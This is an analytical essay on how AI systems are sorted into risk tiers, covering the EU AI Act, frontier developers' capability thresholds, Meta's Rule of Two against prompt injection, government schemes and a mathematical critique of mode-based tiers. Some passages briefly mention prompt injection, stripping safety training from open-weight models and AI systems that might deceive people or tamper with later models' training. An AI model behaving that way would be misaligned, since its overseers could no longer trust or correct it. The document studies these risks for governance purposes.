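A tool that turns each job application into a half-page summary for a recruiter starts in the high-risk category, because Annex III covers the analysis of job applications. If it only restates facts, it could qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, as a tool that sorts degrees into standard categories does. But any summary leaves things out, and the omissions can affect who gets an interview. If the provider designed the tool to highlight how well an applicant fits the job, the summary is an evaluation. It is probably also profiling, because it concerns the person's likely performance at work. Two summarising tools with the same model and permissions could therefore be in different risk categories because of one sentence in their instructions.

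A tool that ranks job applications is high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking, because the European Commission asks only that an evaluation appreciably influence the decision. None of the exemptions fits. The boundary is less clear for search tools. A database of organised CVs is exempt, but a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria and generates a shortlist from CV databases is high-risk. A recruiter who asks for five years' experience and a nursing degree may get much the same list from either. A tool that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is outside the high-risk category if it shows the ranking to nobody else.

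The Act usually imposes much lighter duties for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Annex III has no entry for companionship, so a text-only companion normally falls under Article 50 alone, although such chatbots have been involved in cases of serious harm. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities still apply, but only to practices reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

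The chatbot becomes high-risk if it infers its user's emotions from biometric data. The draft counts a person's voice and typing rhythm as sources of biometric data, but not the words they type, at least in its example of a system that infers emotions to determine the tone of an article. By the same reasoning, a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice would be high-risk, but one that detects it in the user's messages would not, even though it could affect a lonely user just as much.

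Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose agent for office work and asks it to fill a vacancy. The agent scores the applications, emails rejections and books interviews. Its risk category depends on how the provider presented it. If the sales materials and documents describe an agent for any kind of work and do not consistently exclude uses such as hiring, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this if the advertising showed the agent screening CVs.

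If the provider had clearly excluded hiring, the agent would not have been high-risk when the employer bought it. The employer would change the agent's intended purpose by using it for hiring. Under Article 25, the employer would then take on a provider's obligations and be responsible for the compliance of a system it did not build.

The agent's interview bookings would also lose the exemption that a separate scheduler has. The Commission assesses linked components as one system to stop providers from splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. One passage of the draft applies this approach to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Another passage seems to rule out the exemption for any component of an agentic system, whether or not the linked actions serve such a purpose. If the final guidelines keep the broader wording, interaction mode will matter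 more than the Act's text suggests, because the same scheduling function could be exempt on its own but high-risk inside an agent.

### The position in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendments mostly affect timing and enforcement. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. The Slovenian regulator AKOS concludes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the basic risk-based approach is unchanged.

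The main dates are now as follows:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
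| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I, originally due in August 2027 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The two standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025, and the European Parliament reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The new dates also won't apply to some systems. According to the draft guidelines, high-risk systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

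Some of the Omnibus changes could move systems between categories or change the duties that apply to them. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes a new definition of "safety component", the term that determines whether AI inside a regulated product can be high-risk. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a product law already provides equal or better protection.

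The Omnibus also drew criticism from consumer and industry groups. The political deal in May restored mandatory registration in the EU database, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, but the consumer group BEUC still objected that the deal weakened key protections. The industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification.

The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It aimed to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The transparency guidelines are further along; the Commission published them on 20 July.

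The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission considers that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, so the rules for an agent depend on its use, its contact with people and its underlying model. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

### Criticisms and replies

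A list of uses can become outdated. Annex III, published with the rest of the Act in July 2024, has no entry for companionship or for general office agents. The Commission reviews the Act's lists every year and published its first review on 22 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It can also add uses without a new law, but Article 7 confines these additions to the eight existing areas. The Commission could therefore add another employment use, but companionship would probably need an amendment by Parliament and the member states, a longer process that was also used for the new ban on "nudification" apps.

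Intended purpose is also an awkward basis for classifying products that have many uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the draft in effect presumes that broadly marketed systems are high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its documents, which "may set a high bar". Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls this a "very significant expansion" that could bring the providers and deployers of chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Both firms advise companies that would bear the cost, but their reading follows the draft closely.

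The presumption prevents a provider from avoiding the rules by describing its product vaguely, but two identical agents may still be in different categories because one company worded its brochure more carefully. If a customer then uses an agent in a way the brochure excludes, the repurposing rule determines who is responsible. A large employer with lawyers can manage this, but a small firm that asks its office agent to sort forty CVs may never learn that it has become a provider, and the rule cannot reduce the risk to applicants if the firm does not know about it.

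The exemption in Article 6(3) has a different weakness, because providers have a financial reason to claim it. The law firm Freshfields says providers "self-declare" that their system is not high-risk. The safeguards are stronger than those for Stanford's self-certified agents, since a provider must give written reasons and register the system in a database, and risks a fine. The Commission also encourages buyers to check the database before a purchase.

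These safeguards apply only to providers that accept that Annex III covers their system. A provider that decides its product is outside the list has no assessment to document under Article 6(4) and no exemption to register. For example, a provider that decides its CV tool is a search engine with no role in selection would leave no record for an authority to examine. Such mistakes could be more common than false exemptions and harder to find.

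The main argument for basing tiers on use is that use determines what people stand to lose. The European Commission justifies its treatment of hiring on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers have much more power and information than applicants. Both reasons apply whether a tool only displays a ranking or sends the rejections itself. Use-based categories also remain valid through many technical changes. If a vendor replaces the model inside a ranking tool, the tool keeps its category because it still ranks applicants, whereas a tier based on capability might need a new assessment.

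A system's risk depends on how often it errs and how many people it affects, as well as on the stakes of its use. The Act puts a hiring tool in the same category whether it misjudges applicants often or rarely, and whether it screens twenty applicants or a million. The high-risk requirements are supposed to reduce errors, but nobody can yet measure whether they do, because the rules for the uses in Annex III do not apply until December 2027.

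## Tiers keyed to capability, affordances and context

Other schemes give more weight than the EU AI Act does to what a model can do, what a deployment connects it to, or who would suffer from its mistakes. These criteria take different amounts of work to apply. Assessing capability requires testing the model, while a list of tools and permissions shows most of a system's affordances. Assessing deployment context requires a judgement about the people and decisions involved.

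### Capability thresholds

Several leading AI developers set capability thresholds for their most powerful models. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might enable, such as making a biological weapon. If a new model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, whether people use the model in a chat window or as an agent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there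 may be only hundreds.

For CB-1 models, Anthropic promises protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and stronger security. For CB-2 models, it would cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong. It also recommends that any developer with a CB-2 model be able to withstand well-resourced attackers.

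In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same two ratings and the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 received the same ratings and protections in September, "with some uncertainty". All three models are in the same tier, which does not reflect Anthropic's doubts about how close some of them are to the next one.

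OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, High capability in biology or chemistry requires security controls and, for outside users, protection against misuse, but High capability in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability.

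OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The company strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and has since applied the same principle to cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, and the company runs early warning tests that should alert it before a model reaches one.

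Autonomy has a limited role in these frameworks. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability did not justify stricter safeguards at the levels it had first considered, and made it a reason to run further tests instead. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy among the areas for which it is still developing tests.

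One of Anthropic's current thresholds depends partly on how a system is deployed. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals independently and deceive people. The company expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, because those systems could tamper with the training of later models. A model could therefore meet this threshold in one organisation but not in another.

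### Problems with capability thresholds

Good tests take a lot of time and resources. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make a dangerous model look safe. Much of the evidence for CB-2 comes from scarce experts who work with the model. Measuring directly whether a model helps novices with laboratory work requires a real laboratory and a control group, as in a 2026 trial with 153 participants.

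Tests also measure only what the current model can do. Anthropic once planned to leave a safety margin between its tests and each threshold, but found that evaluation methods were too immature to determine the margin's size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and lists among the assessment's limitations that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached CB-2, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

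Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has one for models that could automate AI research, and in February 2026 it said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. An earlier version of its policy noted that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The company has also stopped listing the exact controls that future levels will require, because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This is more flexible, but two developers could reach the same threshold and adopt very different safeguards.

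Capability alone cannot distinguish between deployments of the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Safeguards can also change after launch. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut these blocks by about 85% but kept those on fields such as virology and toxicology. Biology students could then get far more help from the model, although its capability tier had not changed.

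Users can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from one such model for under $200. The developer's safety tests are therefore a poor guide to the modified versions that people use.

Researchers also cannot check the thresholds against an accident record, because the thresholds concern catastrophes that have not happened. They can test whether a model helps people with steps towards a weapon, but not whether models above CB-1 cause more attacks than those below it.

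A simple numerical measure would avoid much of the cost. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The suggested measure was perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

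Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it without recruiting experts or designing new tasks.

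Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity might not restrict it. Perplexity also could not replace a threshold such as CB-2, because a general score for predicting text does not show what a model can do for a weapons team.

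### Counting affordances

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the concept of affordances for auditors in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023). Their definition covers any resource or opportunity for influencing the world that a system's environment offers, and it leads them to distinguish three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any possible set of affordances.
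- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present abilities to gain new affordances.

Suppose an agent has a web browser but no email account. Sending email is a reachable capability, rather than a contextual one, if the agent can open an account on a website. A list of the tools a company has given an agent may therefore understate what the agent can do. Developers test for something close to absolute capability, while the risk in a particular hospital or bank depends on the model's contextual and reachable capabilities there.

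In October 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, published a simple rule based on affordances, the *Agents Rule of Two*. It is a response to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material that the agent will read. The rule counts three properties:

- The agent processes input from sources its operator cannot trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
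- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. If it needs all three, Meta says it should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval of its actions. The count does not follow interaction mode, as some simple examples show:

| System | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or outside messages | Count |
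|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search of a public staff handbook | No | No | No | 0 |
| Read-only summary of one person's incoming email | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Autonomous agent that reschedules appointments using only the hospital's own records | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Chatbot that looks up customers' accounts and issues refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Under this rule, the conversational system needs supervision and the autonomous one doesn't. A person can usually count the properties from a system's settings, without testing the model, and knows to count again when the system gets a new tool or data source. Untrusted input is probably the hardest property to judge, since even the hospital's own records might contain notes copied from patients' messages.

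The rule treats every combination of two properties alike. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to make changes can do harm even without access to private data. Meta has also cautioned that the rule covers only some of agents' risks. The rule does not count ordinary mistakes or their consequences, so a drug search that gives a nurse the wrong dose for a newborn could have none of the three properties. Meta illustrated the rule with example designs but did not compare incident rates for agents with two and three properties.

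### Government schemes based on context

Canada's government asks about consequences first. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people or to support them. Before using such a system, a department fills in the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected, the data and the technology. The answers earn points, and the share of the maximum score determines one of four levels:

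| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |

A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Canada mostly uses the stakes to decide how much autonomy a system may have, whereas a scheme based on mode uses a system's autonomy to decide how much oversight it needs. The two approaches overlap, because Canada's questionnaire also asks whether the system will assist or replace a human decision-maker.

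Departments can lower their impact score by planning safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If they earn at least 80% of the available points for these, the tool deducts 15% from the score. A system just over the boundary could then fall from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. The EU AI Act gives no such credit for a promise of human review.

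The US government has a single category instead of levels. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees its decisions, so a read-only risk score can qualify. However, an agency could argue that a score is one factor among many and not a "principal basis", even if its staff nearly always follow it.

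In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary and has no fixed tiers. It asks organisations to consider the impact and likelihood of a failure. The factors for impact include the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether the agent can write as well as read, and whether its actions are reversible. Those for likelihood include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Interaction mode therefore affects both assessments, but neither depends on it alone. IMDA also advises organisations to limit agents' tools and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

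These schemes cover harm that a mode-based scheme can miss, but they rely on predictions. Canada publishes completed assessments, which show what departments expected before launch. Researchers would need evidence from after launch, such as successful appeals per thousand decisions, to find out whether Level III systems do more harm than Level II systems. Singapore's framework is harder to test because each organisation weighs the factors in its own way, so there is no common ranking to compare with outcomes.

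### Combining the keys

A scheme that assigns tiers using several factors needs a rule for combining them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Some concern autonomy or affordances, such as the agent's authority to act, the systems it can reach and the ways data can leave. Others concern context, such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of people a failure would affect. None of the twelve measures the capability of the underlying model.

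Liu and colleagues place an agent in the highest tier if it scores 3 on any dimension, so that several low scores can't hide one serious danger. Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' user-role scale also puts an agent in that tier. The formula includes the average score too, with a cut-off of 1.5 between the low and medium tiers, but the average never changes the result. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. In practice, the highest score determines the tier, apart from adjustments for the autonomy level.

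Liu and colleagues apply the method to seven typical kinds of agent, including these five:

| Kind of agent | User-role level | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | 3 | High |

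Decision support ranks above an agent that makes payments, even though it only advises people, because some advisory systems, such as clinical ones, handle regulated data. This ranking clearly departs from tiering by interaction mode, but it depends partly on a questionable score. The example gives the transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems, although the written criteria assign a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. With a 3, the agent would also be in the highest tier.

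None of the seven kinds falls in the lowest tier. Remembering earlier messages in a session is enough for a score of 2, so even a simple chatbot is usually at least medium. Each added dimension also gives an agent another chance to score 3 and enter the highest tier. If each of the twelve dimensions had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be in that tier. The share would be lower in practice because real scores tend to rise together. Still, a tier this easy to enter will probably contain systems with very different risks. Liu and colleagues accept that the method may seem too restrictive, and cite a useful speech tool in Britain's National Health Service that has high-risk features. They argue that finding such features early helps developers build in protections.

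MAIAM also assigns the highest tier that any of its ratings indicates, but capability is one of its four axes. The others are autonomy, the consequences in the field of use, and a combined rating for declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The tier determines who may obtain a system. Anyone could use the AI in the lowest tier, which is for learning, while only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A stated purpose can raise a system's tier but cannot lower it, so a school tutor with frontier-level capability would still be in the top tier. This makes sense if the danger is that someone will misuse or copy the model, but it is less suitable for deciding how closely a school should supervise the tutor's lessons.

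In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil give each agent separate ratings for capability, from C1 to C5, and allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5. Capability here means skill at reasoning, planning and using tools, not the dangerous knowledge that Anthropic and OpenAI test for. The capability level sets an upper limit on the autonomy reviewers may allow. Reviewers then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, developers must redesign the system.

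Zheng and colleagues describe two systems deployed at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could run whole workflows by itself (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers make decisions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it may only advise (A2) because mistakes could endanger workers and are often irreversible. ExxonMobil therefore gives less autonomy to the system whose mistakes have more serious consequences. A scheme based on interaction mode would put the data repair system in the higher tier.

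Restricting the second system to advice may not reduce the danger much. Zheng and colleagues say that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but they also say that nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent source of truth. An engineer might install equipment of the wrong size if the recommendation looks plausible. The framework also relies on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaire to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so it organises that judgement but doesn't add a new way to measure risk.

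None of these three schemes has been tested against outcomes. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative, and MAIAM's curves relating capability to access are sketches that aren't based on measurements. Zheng and colleagues say their two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error or accident rates and leave a wider evaluation for later.

### Continuous dimensions

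Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that regulators should measure systems on continuous scales before sorting them into tiers. They propose three scales: how much authority a system has over decisions, how independently it operates, and how responsibility is divided among the people and organisations involved. The tiers would remain, but the cut-offs between them would be adjustable. Doctors do something similar with body mass index, which is continuous but has cut-offs at 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. Lenders use cut-offs for credit scores and move them when the economy changes.

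The main advantage is that an organisation could notice a system changing before it crosses a boundary. Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital record how often clinicians override an AI diagnosis. A falling rate could reveal that clinicians have come to defer to an advisory tool. Neither tiers based on formal permission nor the Rule of Two would show this change.

Engin and Hand do not want the cut-offs to move constantly, because organisations need stable rules. They suggest keeping tiers such as those in the EU AI Act as a baseline and using the scales to adjust oversight within them. They have not tested this approach and acknowledge that there is no standard way to place systems on the scales. Override rates, for example, can be hard to interpret. If doctors override 2% of an AI system's diagnoses, the system may be right 98% of the time, or the doctors may have stopped checking. To find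 out which, the hospital would have to compare a sample of the diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have.

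## What theory predicts about a single tier key

A hospital can estimate how often an AI's mistakes get past its doctors by checking which diagnoses they override and which of those were wrong. This rate is one of four quantities that together determine how much harm a system does. Interaction mode mostly affects this rate, so it ranks systems well only if the other three quantities differ little between systems or happen to rise with the rate.

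### Four factors

The expected harm from a system over a stated period is

N × p × q × s

- N is the number of uses.
- p is the chance that a use produces a faulty output, or one that somebody misuses.
- q is the chance that this output takes effect without anybody correcting it.
- s is the average severity of the harm when it does.

A mistake by a read-only or conversational system usually takes effect only if a person accepts it, whereas an autonomous system's mistake takes effect unless something stops it, so q should be higher for autonomous systems. The number of uses depends on how popular the system is, p depends on the model and the task, and s depends on the stakes.

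If two systems have the same N, p and s, ranking them by mode puts them in the right order. If those factors differ, the order can be wrong. For example, if an autonomous system's q is three times that of an advisory system, the advisory system still does more harm when its N × p × s is more than three times as large. The effect of mode is also limited, because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If people let through 30% of an adviser's mistakes, an autonomous system's q can be at most about 3.3 times as high. The other factors can differ far more, because a service may have ten users or ten million, and a mistake may waste a minute of someone's time or kill them.

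Mode may affect severity too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, offers "autonomy raises failure severity" as a design rule. The main damage is wasted time and bad advice when agents have little autonomy, and unsafe changes that engineers are slow to reverse when they have more. The rule is qualitative and not based on measurements. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed scoring scheme for AI agents, builds a similar assumption into its scale for potential harm. Retrieval with no further action scores 1, recommendations to a human decision-maker score 5, and unconfirmed write access to a trading or credit system scores 10. Severity scores assigned this way will rate autonomous systems as more dangerous because the scale already assumes they are.

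The link between mode and q also has exceptions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the OECD's autonomy levels but adds that the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. If a chatbot gives a lonely user dangerous advice, the user might recognise it as bad, but nobody else has a chance to, so a conversational system can have a high q. Misuse is an even clearer exception, because a person who asks for help with a weapon wants the harmful answer and will not correct it. In that case q is close to 1 even if the system only talks.

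### An invented example

The following figures are invented. One system gives advice to the public, and the other books appointments by itself.

| | Advice tool | Autonomous scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a faulty output (p) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance it takes effect uncorrected (q) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Severity (s) | €200 | €20 |
| Expected harm | €600,000 | €1,900 |
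| Expected harm per use | €0.60 | €0.19 |

The advice tool does about 316 times as much total harm as the scheduler. Most of the gap comes from its hundredfold greater use, which matters to a regulator choosing where to send inspectors. The ordering test compares systems at equal use, and there the advice tool is still about three times as risky. Yet a scheme based on mode would put the scheduler in the higher tier.

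Changing one factor can reverse the order. The scheduler would be riskier per use than the advice tool if a wrong booking cost more than about €63 instead of €20, or if the advice tool's users caught more than about 90% of its mistakes instead of 70%. Removing the scheduler's last checks would matter much less, raising its q from 0.95 to 1 and its expected harm from €1,900 to €2,000.

A simple calculation shows how quickly mode becomes a worse predictor of risk as the other factors vary more. Suppose we pick one advisory and one autonomous system at random and compare their harm per use. We assume that p × s follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) that is the same for both modes and unrelated to q. The table gives the chance that the autonomous system is riskier, under two assumptions about how well people correct advice.

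| About two-thirds of systems have a p × s within this factor of the median | People catch 70% of bad advice (q = 0.3) | People catch 95% of bad advice (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 64% | 82% |
| 100 | 57% | 67% |

The autonomous system's q is 0.95 throughout. In the bottom row, interaction mode does little better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Mode works well if the systems have similar stakes and error rates, as the tools of a single office might.

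### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a table of frequency levels against severity levels in which each cell's colour sets its priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that such tables can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs fall into the same category even when one risk is far larger than the other.

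Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof and gives the geometric reason. Risk is frequency times severity, so hazards with equal risk lie on a curve along which frequency falls as severity rises. The cell boundaries are straight horizontal and vertical lines, which cannot follow the curve, so some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours.

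The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Cox's example is a matrix with two levels on each side. It rates a hazard low if both frequency and severity are low, and medium if only one of them is. Both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, although its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, so the matrix rates it medium, although its risk is only 0.035. Every medium hazard on this line is less risky than every low one, so a random ranking would do better than the matrix.

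Cox's proof also applies to schemes with one key. He set a minimum standard, called weak consistency, under which every hazard in the top category must be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one. A matrix can meet this standard only if no cell in its lowest row or column has the top rating. In a matrix with q on one axis and severity on the other, a scheme based on mode fails because it gives the top rating to the whole autonomous column, including the cell with the lowest severity. A system in its highest tier can therefore be less risky than one in its lowest. The proof shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on where real systems lie in the table.

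Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They placed twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions in a matrix, using Canadian frequencies from 1987 to 1996 and their own ratings of severity. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix put its categories in the right order, although its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They found misrankings only after adding invented hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but should not base those decisions on the colours alone.

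### Does caution create a negative correlation?

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations in many fields because people work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. Deployers of AI may do the same by granting autonomy mainly where mistakes do little harm. ExxonMobil did this with its two systems, and Canada requires a person to make the final decision where the stakes are high. Srivastava and Sah (2026) derive the same behaviour mathematically in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. In their model, a deployer minimises the combined cost of automation, oversight and expected harm, so the best level of automation falls as severity rises.

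The effect on tiers depends on how strongly deployers respond. Suppose that for every tenfold rise in severity, a deployer adds enough review to halve q:

| Severity of a mistake (s) | Chance it takes effect (q) | Expected harm per faulty output (q × s) |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0.9 | €18 |
| €200 | 0.45 | €90 |
| €2,000 | 0.225 | €450 |

With p the same for all three jobs, the most autonomous system is the safest, so ranking the jobs by mode puts them in exactly the reverse order of risk. For that ranking to be correct, q would have to fall by more than a factor of ten with each tenfold rise in severity. For the €2,000 job, q would have to be below 0.009, so reviewers would have to miss fewer than one mistake in a hundred. Moderate caution is therefore enough to reverse the order unless review is very effective.

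Removing the reviewer from any of the three jobs would still raise that job's risk, so interaction mode can show that a job needs more oversight, but not which of several jobs needs it most.

Deployers might not be this cautious. In the model, the deployer minimises cost and pays for all the harm, but an employer with a poor hiring tool may never pay for the harm to rejected applicants. Some high-stakes work, such as automated share trading, also moves too fast for a person to approve each action. If such cases are common, autonomy and severity could be positively correlated, and mode would rank systems by risk better than it would if the two were independent. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether highly automated systems tend to be in higher-stakes fields.

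### A Bayesian model of how failures spread

Srivastava and Sah express the expected loss from one decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, H is harm, S is the severity of the loss, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The three terms correspond to p, q and s. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. Under the model's assumptions, it equals the probability that somebody or something carries out the failed output. An organisation can update its estimate of this probability as incidents accumulate. It can also influence the probability directly, for example by adding an approval step or a faster off switch.

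Automation in this model covers more than interaction mode. Its level is the highest of three scores, which measure who makes the decision, how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone would detect a failure. A system that needs approval for every action scores 0.5 on the first measure, but its automation level could be close to 1 if its mistakes stayed hidden for months.

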